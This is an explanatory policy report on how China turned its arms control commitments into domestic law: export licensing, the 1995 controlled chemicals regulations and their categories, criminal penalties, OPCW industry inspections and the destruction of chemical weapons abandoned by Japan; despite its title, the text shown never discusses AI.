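# How China carried out its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile commitments at home, and what this implies for an AI agreement

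## The commitments China made and the kinds of rule that carry them out

National implementation is the work a state does at home to carry out a treaty, such as passing laws, setting up offices and giving officials procedures to follow. Arms control treaties bind governments, but companies and laboratories make and sell many of the chemicals, machines and microbes that a weapons programme could use, so a government that changes nothing at home has little means of complying. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, stresses domestic measures because its inspectors visit private chemical firms as well as government sites.

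China wrote most of the rules that carry out these commitments between 1995 and 2002. In the 1970s it had attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a conspiracy by the Soviet Union and the United States, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN recalled in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019). During the 1990s it joined the NPT, ratified the chemical weapons ban, signed the nuclear test ban and began to copy international export standards into its own regulations.

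### What the four treaties ask

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including China, count as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A nuclear-weapon state may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build them, and it must negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Article III.2 matters most for domestic rules. It bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. A government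 can keep that promise only if it controls what its companies export. China acceded to the treaty on 9 March 1992. It had joined the IAEA in 1984 and later placed civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily, since the NPT does not oblige a nuclear-weapon state to do so.

China acceded on 15 November 1984 to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and not to help others do so. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview *Biological Weapons Convention*, Article IV requires each party to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory. This duty is broad, and the Convention has no list of required statutes and no inspectorate. Parties exchange yearly information forms, known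 as confidence-building measures, which NTI, a US non-proliferation organisation, describes as voluntary.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is far more specific. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they hold. Many toxic chemicals also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Convention lets civilian industry keep making them under monitoring. It groups the chemicals of concern into three Schedules by the risk they pose to the treaty. Under Article VI, each party sends the OPCW declarations, which are formal reports of facilities, materials or activities, and admits OPCW inspectors to declared civilian plants. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers domestic law. A party must criminalize the prohibited activities for people and companies on its territory and for its nationals abroad. It must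 also set up a National Authority as the contact point for the OPCW, and report the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The National Authority can be a separate agency or one or two people in an existing ministry. China signed the Convention in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, and its International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that monitor for them. China signed the treaty in September 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty cannot enter into force until China and several other named states do. Meanwhile, China has taken on part of the preparatory work. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts China's share at 11 monitoring stations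 and one laboratory, and maintains that China has kept to its moratorium on testing throughout. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, has an annex that lists the CTBT among the treaties China "has joined", although China has signed but not ratified it.

### Supplier regimes and political pledges

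The treaties give exporters little guidance on particular goods. Exporting states therefore formed supplier regimes, informal groups that agree on common guidelines and control lists, which each member applies under its own law. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group cover nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items. A member that ignores the guidelines does not break a treaty, though it may anger the other members.

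China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025) that China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. China has not joined the MTCR or the Australia Group, and in the 2025 paper's words it only "maintains contacts" with them, but it has borrowed from their control lists. In a 2003 white paper of the same title, China's State Council Information Office stated that China's nuclear, biological and chemical lists covered "virtually all" of the corresponding international lists, including the Australia Group's, and that its missile list was "generally the same" as the MTCR's technical annex. This is the government's own comparison, and both phrases leave room for gaps.

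China had no missile treaty to join, and its missile commitments were political pledges, made largely in dealings with the United States. In 1992 it declared that it would act in line with the guidelines and parameters of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. In 2000 it declared that it did not intend to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and that it would publish export regulations and a control list.

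No international body collects reports on pledges like these or carries out inspections under them. If two governments interpret a pledge differently, they can only argue about it. Under a domestic regulation, an exporter who ships without permission breaks Chinese law, however Beijing and Washington interpret the original pledge. The regulation constrains the government much less, because its officials still decide which sales to approve.

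### The Chinese instruments

China's highest-ranking rules are laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee passes. The State Council (the central government) issues binding regulations, which rank below laws. Ministry rules rank below these regulations and usually have titles such as "measures" or "detailed rules". A control list, the official list of goods and technologies that need a licence, normally accompanies a regulation or a set of measures.

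The chemical rules show how these kinds of rule fit together. The State Council issued the Regulations on the Administration of the Controlled Chemicals in 1995, and the government added a list of the chemicals in 1996 and detailed implementing rules in 1997, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The regulations named a responsible department and set out the duties of producers and traders, and the list specified which substances those duties covered. In 1998 the government added ten chemicals to the list. A separate list is convenient in a technical field because officials can extend it without reopening the regulation.

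For most of the period, China carried out its commitments mainly through State Council regulations rather than laws passed by the legislature. In *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2025), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a series of regulations from 1987 to 2002, but a dedicated Export Control Law only in 2020. New regulations on dual-use items (goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses) followed in 2024. The main exception was in December 2001, when the legislature's Standing Committee amended the Criminal Law to punish the illegal manufacture, trafficking, transport or stockpiling of toxic substances, infectious pathogens and radioactive materials. The Foreign Ministry presents the chemical part of the amendment as a measure against terrorism, but it also partly meets the CWC's requirement for penal legislation.

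These published rules replaced the direct state control of foreign trade that existed under the planned economy, when the state could stop a sale by administrative order. The 2003 white paper describes a change from "administrative control" to "law-based control", which became necessary as the economy opened and more firms traded abroad.

### How the controls work

As the State Council Information Office described the system in 2003, a Chinese company that wants to sell listed equipment abroad must first register with the responsible central government department. A company that wants to trade in nuclear goods, controlled chemicals or military products must also be designated by the state.

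The company then applies for a licence, which officials grant or refuse case by case. With the application it submits an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what purpose. The buyer also promises not to use the goods for anything else or pass them to anyone else without the Chinese government's consent. For some goods, an official body in the buyer's country and the Chinese embassy there must both authenticate the certificate, and for others the importing government must issue it. These checks exist because a false certificate is an obvious way for a weapons programme to buy through a front company.

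A panel of independent technical experts assesses the risk that the item will contribute to weapons. Officials consider whether the destination country has a programme for weapons of mass destruction or trades closely with a country that does, whether it is under UN sanctions or has links to terrorists, and how well it controls its own exports. They also weigh China's national security and foreign policy, so the decision is partly political. If officials approve the sale, the exporter shows the licence to customs at the border. If the goods or the terms change, the exporter must return the licence and apply again.

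A buyer can try to avoid a control list by looking for an item just outside it. Catch-all controls address this by requiring exporters to apply for a licence if they know or should know that an unlisted item may serve a weapons programme. Officials can also impose temporary controls on specific unlisted items. The catch-all rule is harder to enforce than a list because the authorities have to establish what the exporter knew or should have known.

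Penalties range from warnings, fines and confiscation of the proceeds to loss of the right to trade. Serious cases go to the courts as offences under the Criminal Law, such as smuggling and illegal business operation. This is the government's account of how the system was designed, and parts of the system were unfinished in December 2003. The Ministry of Commerce was still preparing the catalogue that would match items on the control lists to customs codes. Customs officers need this catalogue to recognise a controlled shipment from its paperwork.

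Unlike licensing, which a government uses to monitor its exporters, declarations and inspections let other states monitor the government. Under the CWC, a plant reports to the Chinese authorities, they report to the OPCW, and inspectors visit the plant to check the report. China therefore needed domestic rules requiring companies to provide data and admit inspectors, as well as rules on exports.

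### Resolution 1540

Until 2004 a state's duty to have such controls depended on the treaties it had joined and the pledges it had made. On 28 April of that year the UN Security Council, of which China is a permanent member, made the duty universal. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and so binding on all member states, it ordered every state to do the following:

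- give no support to non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them
- adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons
- account for and protect related materials, police its borders, and maintain export and end-user controls backed by criminal or civil penalties

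The Council wrote the resolution with terrorists and traffickers in mind, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that the third duty is broader, because domestic controls must cover these weapons and materials whoever receives them, including states. Governments must have "appropriate effective" controls, though as the WTO notes, the resolution does not prescribe which ones. The Council recognised that control lists are useful, but only called on states to develop them when necessary. It also set up a committee to receive national reports, with the first due within six months.

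China issued its main export regulations before the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, so the resolution cannot be the reason for them. But it did place China under a binding international duty to keep export controls. This mattered most for missiles, which the resolution covers as means of delivery, because China had previously made only political pledges about them.

### Commitments and rules in order of date

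The table lists China's commitments beside the domestic rules in the same field, with treaty dates from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The order varies. China issued its chemical regulations before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its biological export regulations came 18 years after it acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2003 white paper dates the biological export regulations to October 2002, while the Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) dates them to December, which is probably when they took effect.

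| Field | International commitment | Kind of commitment | Main domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | BWC, acceded November 1984 | Treaty | Criminal Law amendment, December 2001; export regulations and control list, October 2002; Biosecurity Law, 2021 |
| Nuclear | NPT, acceded March 1992 | Treaty | Nuclear materials regulations, 1987; nuclear export regulations, 1997; nuclear dual-use export regulations, 1998 |
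| Nuclear | Promise not to assist facilities outside IAEA safeguards, May 1996 | Political pledge | Written into the 1997 nuclear export regulations |
| Nuclear | Zangger Committee, 1997; Nuclear Suppliers Group, May 2004 | Supplier regimes | Control list with the 1997 regulations; regulations updated November 2006 |
| Missile | Declarations of 1992, 1994 and 2000 | Political pledges | Missile export regulations and control list, August 2002 |
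| Chemical | CWC, signed January 1993, ratified April 1997 | Treaty | Controlled chemicals regulations, 1995; list, 1996; detailed rules, 1997; measures on exports of certain other chemicals and equipment, October 2002 |
| Nuclear testing | CTBT, signed September 1996, not ratified | Treaty not in force | None in the Foreign Ministry's 2025 list |
| All of these weapons and their means of delivery | Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Binding Security Council decision | Regulations above already in place; Export Control Law, 2020; dual-use regulations, 2024 |

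## The 1995 controlled chemicals regulations

The State Council issued its regulations on controlled chemicals on 27 December 1995, sixteen months before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. They have only 27 articles and do not mention the Convention. Article 1 of an English translation, *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995), gives their purpose as public safety and environmental protection. Still, the regulations divide chemicals much as the Convention does, and they require companies to report the data that China needs for its declarations to the OPCW.

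### The four categories

Category 1 covers chemicals that can serve as chemical weapons, Category 2 covers precursors, which react to form those chemicals, and Category 3 covers the main raw materials for chemical weapons. Category 4 covers "specific organic chemicals" other than explosives and pure hydrocarbons. The English translation calls Category 2 "semi-finished articles", but the Chinese text (State Council, *中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例*, 1995) uses the standard term for precursors.

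The first three categories correspond to the treaty's Schedules 1, 2 and 3. The nerve agent sarin is on Schedule 1 and has almost no civilian use. Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Plastics manufacturers use large amounts of phosgene, which is on Schedule 3. Armies used phosgene itself as a weapon in the First World War, so "raw materials" describes Category 3 only loosely.

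Category 4 corresponds to ordinary organic chemicals that are on none of the Convention's Schedules. The Convention still requires states to declare them above certain quantities, because some of the plants that make them could switch to making weapons agents. The Chinese rules are stricter for Category 4 chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

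The table combines the 1995 regulations with the detailed rules now in force, the *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018) of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ("the ministry" in the table).

| Category | Production | Use | Trade inside China | Import and export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only for research, medical care, making medicines or protection, in a small facility that the ministry designates | Ministry approval, for the same purposes | Direct contract between the user and the designated producer | Designated companies only; State Council approval |
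| 2 | Special permit from the ministry, valid for five years | Provincial permit, valid for five years | Provincial permit, valid for five years | Designated companies only; ministry approval |
| 3 | Special permit, as for Category 2 | No permit | No permit | As for Category 2 |
| 4, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Special permit, as for Category 2 | No permit | No permit | No licence under these rules |
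| 4, other | Plant registers with the province before production starts | No permit | No permit | No licence under these rules |

Any other company that wants to import or export chemicals in the first three categories must use a designated company as its agent. For an export, the agent needs a written guarantee from the importing country's government or a body it has entrusted with the task. The guarantee states that the buyer will not use the goods to make chemical weapons or re-export them to a third country. For Category 1, it must also limit the use to the four purposes in the table. Once the agent has approval, it applies to the Ministry of Commerce for the licence, so each Category 2 or 3 deal goes through two ministries. The same procedure applies to production technology and special equipment for Categories 2 and 3.

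The regulations also require companies to keep controlled chemicals in a special warehouse with assigned staff, record everything that enters or leaves, and report any loss or theft to the police and the provincial authorities. Companies need provincial approval before disposing of expired stock. A user who wants to change the purpose of a chemical must go back to the office that approved the original use.

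Penalties are mostly administrative. When a company makes controlled chemicals unlawfully, officials first order it to correct the violation, and under article 21 they fine it only if it misses the deadline. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $29,000. In serious cases the provincial government can suspend production. For unlawful use, hiding data or obstructing officials, the maximum is 50,000 yuan. Penalties for illegal trade are heavier, since officials confiscate the goods and the income and can add a fine of one to two times the turnover.

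The 2018 rules add smaller fines, including one of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,400) for a plant that refuses or obstructs an international inspection. A company risks a lower fine for turning away OPCW inspectors than for obstructing Chinese ones, probably because ministry rules rank below State Council regulations. A large chemical company could easily pay any of these fixed fines. The permit conditions are a stronger deterrent, because an applicant for a production, trade or use permit must have no record of violations in the previous five years, and officials check the conditions again at renewal.

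### Which rules still apply

The 1995 regulations remain in force with few changes. The State Council amended them on 8 January 2011, in a decision that repealed or revised a batch of regulations, but did not change the four categories or the production permits. The amended text still assigns the work to "the department in charge of chemical industry", which was the Ministry of Chemical Industry in 1995 and is now the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Because the text names a function instead of a ministry, the government could reorganise its ministries without rewriting the regulations.

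The list of chemicals dates from 1996. According to ChemRadar's *List of Various Chemicals Subject to Supervision and Control* (2020), an entry in a database of chemical law, the ministry issued the current version and brought it into force on 3 June 2020. In 1998 the government added ten chemicals to Category 3 in a separate list, which still applies. The treaty's Schedule 3 had not changed, so China's category is wider than the Schedule.

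The detailed rules have changed most. The first version, the Ministry of Chemical Industry's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997), came out on 10 March 1997, about six weeks before China ratified the Convention. A large part of the rules prepared companies for inspection. Chinese officials could follow a chemical through the plant from the delivery of raw materials to the treatment of waste, take samples, and ask for three years of production figures. They could not demand prices, financial accounts, personnel files, research data or patent documents. The list of areas open to Chinese officials closely follows the list for OPCW inspectors in the Convention's Verification Annex. Under Article 53, international inspectors would check the same facilities once China had ratified the Convention and it had entered into force.

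In March 2018 the ministry opened a one-month public consultation on a revision, with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *工业和信息化部关于《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）公开征求意见的通知* (2018). The new rules took effect on 1 January 2019 and replaced the 1997 version. Unlike the regulations above them, they name compliance with the Convention as one of their purposes. They also made several practical changes:

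- Officials must decide most applications within fixed periods, usually 20 working days at each level of government.
- Importers and exporters of controlled chemicals report their figures once a year instead of every quarter.
- Companies file data through a national declaration system. The 1997 rules had prohibited any computer holding such data from connecting to the internet.
- The maximum fine for building a plant without approval fell from 200,000 to 30,000 yuan, though officials can still order the company to dismantle it.

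The Chinese Government's 2002 *Measures on Export Control of Certain Chemicals and Related Equipment and Technologies*, which no longer apply, covered goods outside the 1995 regulations, namely chemicals not on the treaty's Schedules and the equipment and technology for making chemical weapons. The foreign trade ministry had 45 working days to decide on a licence, but sales with a significant effect on security or foreign policy went to the State Council, which had no deadline.

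Article 16 of the 2002 measures was a catch-all control, but it banned exports that the buyer would use directly for chemical weapons or their precursors, rather than requiring a licence for them. The penalties were heavier than in 1995. An unlicensed exporter could face prosecution or, in less serious cases, a fine of two to five times the illegal income.

China revised the control list for these measures in 2022. In 2024 the State Council's *Regulation on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* replaced the separate export rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related dual-use goods. The regulation and a single dual-use control list took effect on 1 December 2024, according to ChemRadar's *Regulation on the Export Control of Dual-use Items* (2024) and *List of Dual-Use Items Subject to Export Control* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described the 2002 measures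 in its August 2025 account of the chemical rules and did not mention their repeal.

The 1995 regulations still govern exports of controlled chemicals. For matters they do not cover, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology applies the 2020 Export Control Law and the 2024 dual-use regulation. The Foreign Ministry's account dates the latest amendment to the 1995 regulations to 2011 and mentions no revision in progress.

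Many controlled chemicals also fall under China's general chemical safety rules, which aim mainly to prevent accidents. In December 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress turned these rules into a law, the *中华人民共和国危险化学品安全法* (2025). The law covers toxic, corrosive, explosive and flammable chemicals, and World Energy's *China's Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law Officially Passed* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 May 2026. A plant that makes a toxic controlled chemical has to comply with both this law and the controlled chemicals regulations.

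### The offices that carry out the rules

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes a structure much larger than the Convention requires. A joint meeting of 17 government bodies leads it. The meeting studies the main problems of implementation, proposes changes to the rules, coordinates the reception of OPCW inspectors and guides the management of controlled chemicals nationwide. An implementation office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles daily work. The Foreign Ministry runs a separate office for the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945.

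Provincial governments have their own implementation bodies, and regions with large chemical industries also have city and county offices. Under the 2018 rules, each level of government pays for this work from its own budget. The provinces do much of the checking. They review applications, visit plants and verify data before anything reaches Beijing.

A regional notice shows how the rules reach local officials. In April 2019 the Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology (2019) told prefectures and cities to study the new detailed rules and find out which local companies made or used controlled chemicals. They had until 1 May to send a table of these companies to the region's implementation office. The department described an industry of many small and medium-sized firms, scattered across the region, with equipment of uneven quality. It wanted each company to assign someone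 to declarations and prepare a plan for international inspections, and it asked local officials to guard against irregular exports.

The survey may have been a routine update after the rules changed, but it was still necessary more than twenty years after the State Council issued the regulations. The national figures depend on how well local offices do such surveys, because a small firm that unknowingly makes a listed chemical will not appear in them unless a local official finds it.

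Hong Kong and Macao have separate rules under the "one country, two systems" principle. Each government issues its own regulations and administrative orders on scheduled chemicals and supervises their production and trade. Both send their annual declarations to the OPCW through the central government.

### One plant from building permit to declaration

Under the 2018 rules, a company that wants to build a plant to make thiodiglycol, the Schedule 2 chemical mentioned above, needs approval before construction begins. It applies to the provincial industry department, which has 20 working days to review the application and forward it with an opinion to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry then has another 20 working days to decide.

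When the plant is finished, the company has 40 working days to ask the province for an acceptance check. The plant fails if its rated capacity is 150% or more of the design capacity, since it could then make far more than the authorities had approved. It also fails if the company seriously misled officials in its application. The company then has six months to correct the problem and apply again. If the plant passes, the ministry must confirm the result.

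The company still cannot start production until it has a special permit. To get one, it must show that it has suitable premises, technology and qualified staff, meets local environmental and safety requirements, and can fulfil the duties of the Convention. The province sends experts to assess the plant on site and reports to the ministry. The review periods for the building approval and the permit total 80 working days, not counting site assessments. The acceptance check has no fixed period. The permit lasts five years, and the company must apply for renewal six months before it expires.

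Once production begins, the company may sell thiodiglycol only to buyers with a Category 2 trade or use permit. It checks the buyer's permit and keeps a copy. A trading company that buys the chemical must check the producer's permit in the same way and report its sales to the province every January and July. The buyer and seller therefore each have a record of the sale, which officials can compare if some of the chemical goes missing. The producer must keep its production records for at least three years.

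The company uses the national declaration system to report its past year's activity to the government on one form and the amounts it expects to produce on another. If it later plans to exceed the forecast, it must file a change at least 20 working days before the extra production starts. The company files where the plant is located, even if its headquarters are in another province. This makes it less likely that two provinces will both count the plant or both miss it. Some diluted products are exempt, because the ministry can set concentrations below which a company need not declare a chemical or obtain an import or export licence.

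The province checks and combines the forms from its plants and sends them to the ministry, which prepares the national declaration. The declaration for 2022 covered 1,450 plant sites, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If a plant's output reaches the treaty's threshold for verification, the company must also be ready to answer OPCW inspectors' questions, show them the areas within their mandate, cooperate with sampling and provide working space.

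The obligations continue when the plant closes. The company must send the province a plan for the equipment, remaining stock and data, and hand its production records to the local authorities. Without these requirements, a closed plant could leave behind a usable production line and incomplete records.

### Chemical weapons in Chinese criminal law

The 1995 regulations define no crimes, although the Convention requires criminal penalties. Article 25 of the regulations refers criminal cases to "relevant laws", which mainly means the Criminal Law. That law appears to have no separate offence of making or possessing chemical weapons.

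The clearest evidence is a table of Chinese legislation that the 1540 Committee compiled in about 2014. The UN Security Council set up the committee to monitor how states carry out Resolution 1540. For each prohibited activity, the committee lists the Chinese provisions that ban and punish it. For the manufacture of chemical weapons, it cites article 9 of the Criminal Law, the 1995 regulations and the safety rules for hazardous chemicals. Article 9 extends Chinese criminal jurisdiction to offences under treaties that China has joined, but it does not define an offence or set a penalty. For penalties, the committee cites general provisions on endangering public safety, chiefly articles 114, 125 and 127. It drew mostly on China's own reports and did not intend the table as a judgement on compliance.

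The main offence in this field comes from Amendment No. 3 to the Criminal Law, which dealt with toxic substances in 2001. The offence requires a danger to public safety, and it would cover a person who made sarin in a private laboratory. It would also cover a poison on none of China's chemical lists, because the offence does not depend on them.

The Chinese offence matches the Convention less closely on preparatory work. The Convention defines chemical weapons largely by their purpose, so the definition includes munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and precursors intended for weapons. It also bans development. To prove the Chinese offence, a prosecutor has to show that there was a toxic substance and a danger to the public. Someone who designed a chemical shell, or who bought a precursor of low toxicity to make a weapon, might not meet that test. The general rules on accomplices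 could help the prosecutor if other people were involved. If the precursor was in Category 2, the buyer would also have broken the 1995 regulations by using it without a permit, but the maximum fine for that is 50,000 yuan.

The OPCW nevertheless counts China as fully compliant on this point. Its *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) credits China with every basic measure, including the prohibition of chemical weapons, criminal penalties and jurisdiction over Chinese nationals abroad. Of the Convention's 193 parties, 148 had full penalties for chemical weapons. The OPCW based its assessment on information from the governments themselves. It also accepts a licensing system as a prohibition if the system rules out permits for banned activities. China's combination of permits and general criminal offences can meet that standard without a specific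 chemical weapons offence.

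## International chemical weapons inspections in China

China's chemical declarations are based on figures from its own companies and officials, so the OPCW sends inspectors to some of the declared plants each year to check the figures. China has received more of these industry inspections than any other country. It also hosts OPCW inspectors at the sites where Japan is destroying chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in 1945.

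### How an industry inspection runs

Under the Convention's Verification Annex, Schedule 2 plants get less warning of inspections than plants that make lower-risk chemicals, and inspectors have more time there. The worldwide figures in the table come from the OPCW's report on its work in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Type of plant | How the OPCW selects it | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length | Inspections worldwide, 2024 |
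|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | By risk, after a first inspection | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | At random, weighted for geographical spread | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | At random, weighted for geographical spread | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 |

Another 11 inspections took place at facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which brought the total to 200.

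OPCW staff choose the plant and notify the government, not the company. In China, the implementation office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then has two to five days to prepare the province and the plant. Inspectors enter through airports or other points of entry the government has designated. Under the Annex, they must be able to reach any plant from at least one of these points within 12 hours.

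Hosting inspections was difficult during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) lists the exceptions it made for inspectors. It opened five temporary points of entry, admitted teams during public holidays and accepted inspections in two consecutive weeks. It also let a single team inspect Schedule 2 plants in different provinces on one trip. Even so, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted only 15 industry inspections in 2022, 14 of them at Schedule 2 plants.

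Chinese escorts can accompany the team throughout its stay. At the plant, staff give a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The inspectors then compare the plant with its declaration. They ask what it makes and how much it could make, walk through the production area, and look for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. The Chinese government trains and advises local officials and companies on receiving inspectors.

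Companies worry that inspectors will see trade secrets, so part of the access is negotiable. At a plant that makes Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals, inspectors concentrate on the declared production units. They need their hosts' agreement to look at records, and they must negotiate how much they can see of any other part of the site they want to visit to clear up an ambiguity. A company can use these rules to hide an unrelated process, but the inspectors may then be unable to resolve the ambiguity.

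If the inspectors want a sample, plant staff or officials usually take it while the inspectors watch, and the hosts may keep a portion for their own analysis. The inspectors bring their own equipment to analyse samples on site. This equipment is expensive to transport, so China wants the OPCW to prioritise higher-risk Schedule 2 plants when it plans inspections with sampling.

Before leaving, the team goes through its preliminary findings with the hosts. It has ten days to send the government a final report, and the government can attach comments. If inspectors leave with unanswered questions, they can record an "uncertainty" or an "issue requiring further attention". China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2025) claims more than 500 industry inspections without a single "issue requiring further attention". The OPCW keeps inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot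 check this. The claim also does not rule out smaller errors that inspectors and hosts corrected on the spot.

Such errors are common worldwide. According to China, OPCW inspectors most often find mistakes in a plant's main activities, its capacity to make Schedule 2 chemicals, its product codes and the number of production units on the site. Many companies struggle to tell which of their products count as "discrete organic chemicals", the Convention's term for ordinary organic chemicals. In 2018 China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of them, with names, formulas and codes. It checked the catalogue with OPCW staff and published it in 2019 for anyone to download.

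### How often inspectors reach a plant

China's published totals keep rising. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026) gives the latest. Shen submitted the statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, whose 41 member states supervise the organisation's work.

| Date | All OPCW inspections in China | Industry inspections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
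| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | China's State Council Information Office |
| March 2025 | 710 | No separate figure | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| March 2026 | No separate figure | More than 540 | Shen |

The other 146 inspections in the April 2023 total concerned abandoned Japanese weapons. The industry figures for 2023 and 2024 probably cover different sets of inspections. The 2023 figure of 475 includes all Article VI inspections, including those at a military laboratory that makes small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, while the 2024 figure of 508 includes only those at "civilian industrial facilities". This would explain why the total rose by just 33 in about 20 months, even though China reports 33 industry inspections every year from 2023 to 2025.

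China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough to be inspected, about 28% of the world's inspectable sites. At 33 inspections a year, the average Chinese site would be inspected about once every 42 years. The roughly 3,600 inspectable sites elsewhere received about 167 inspections in 2024, a rate of one visit per site every 21 years. An average site in China is therefore about half as likely to be inspected in a given year as one elsewhere.

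The main reason is that the Verification Annex limits the OPCW to 20 inspections a year at a country's Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants combined, however many such plants the country has. If China reaches that limit, about 13 of its 33 inspections would be at Schedule 2 plants, close to the 14 in 2022.

For this reason, the 42-year average describes hardly any plant. Inspectors return to Schedule 2 plants according to risk, so some receive several visits, while many ordinary organic chemical plants have never had one. If 1,200 of the 1,390 sites fall under the limit of 20 inspections a year, each has about a one in 60 chance of being inspected in any year. Those odds give a careless company little to fear, so the accuracy of its declaration depends much more on the provincial officials who check its forms and renew its permits.

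The OPCW is also short of money. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for a return to 241 industry inspections a year worldwide, up from 200 in 2024. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Member states had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of that year's budget.

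China's list of plants has become shorter. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* quotes a Chinese report of March 2008 that counted 1,855 declared sites, 1,737 of them open to inspection. By 2022 the number open to inspection had fallen by a fifth, although China's chemical industry had grown enormously. Small plants may have closed or merged, or companies may have moved away from chemicals the Convention covers. The number would also fall if China left some plants undeclared, and routine inspections could not reveal this, because the OPCW selects plants from the list that China provides.

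### The weapons that Japan left in China

Japanese forces used chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and in 1945 they buried many of them or dumped them in rivers and lakes. People have since found these weapons at more than 120 sites in 18 provinces and regions. In a second position paper, China (2023) says the weapons have caused more than 2,000 Chinese casualties since the war.

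The Convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to destroy them. Japan must therefore provide the money, experts, technology and facilities to destroy those it abandoned in China, and China must give it "appropriate cooperation". The Japanese government accepted this responsibility in a memorandum of July 1999. Chinese teams have since helped to investigate sites, excavate and identify weapons, and store them until Japan can destroy them.

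Japan missed the original deadline of 2007 and later deadlines in 2012, 2016 and 2022. The two governments signed a second memorandum in 2012, after it became clear that Japan would not finish that year. The current plan, which the Executive Council approved in October 2022, requires Japan to finish by the end of 2027 at Haerbaling, a large burial site in Jilin province. That deadline covers only weapons declared by the end of 2022. The plan calls for best efforts or a longer-term schedule at several other sites.

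China blames the delays on too little attention and funding from Japan, and complains that Japan has not given full information about where its army buried the weapons. NTI also mentions cost overruns and allegations of corruption. The work is dangerous because the shells have corroded underground for eighty years. Two Japanese workers went to hospital after an accident with abandoned weapons in June 2026, according to a news digest from IDSA (2026), an Indian defence institute.

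Destruction has nevertheless become much faster. Teams had destroyed 65,903 items by March 2023, more than twelve years after the first facility opened. The OPCW reported that the total had reached 118,620 by the end of 2024, about 77% of the 153,677 items that China had declared. The rate in 2024 was the highest so far because of four large detonation chambers at Haerbaling and mobile facilities in Harbin and Wuhan. About 35,000 declared items remained, but there may be many more underground. NTI cites an older estimate that there were originally about 700,000.

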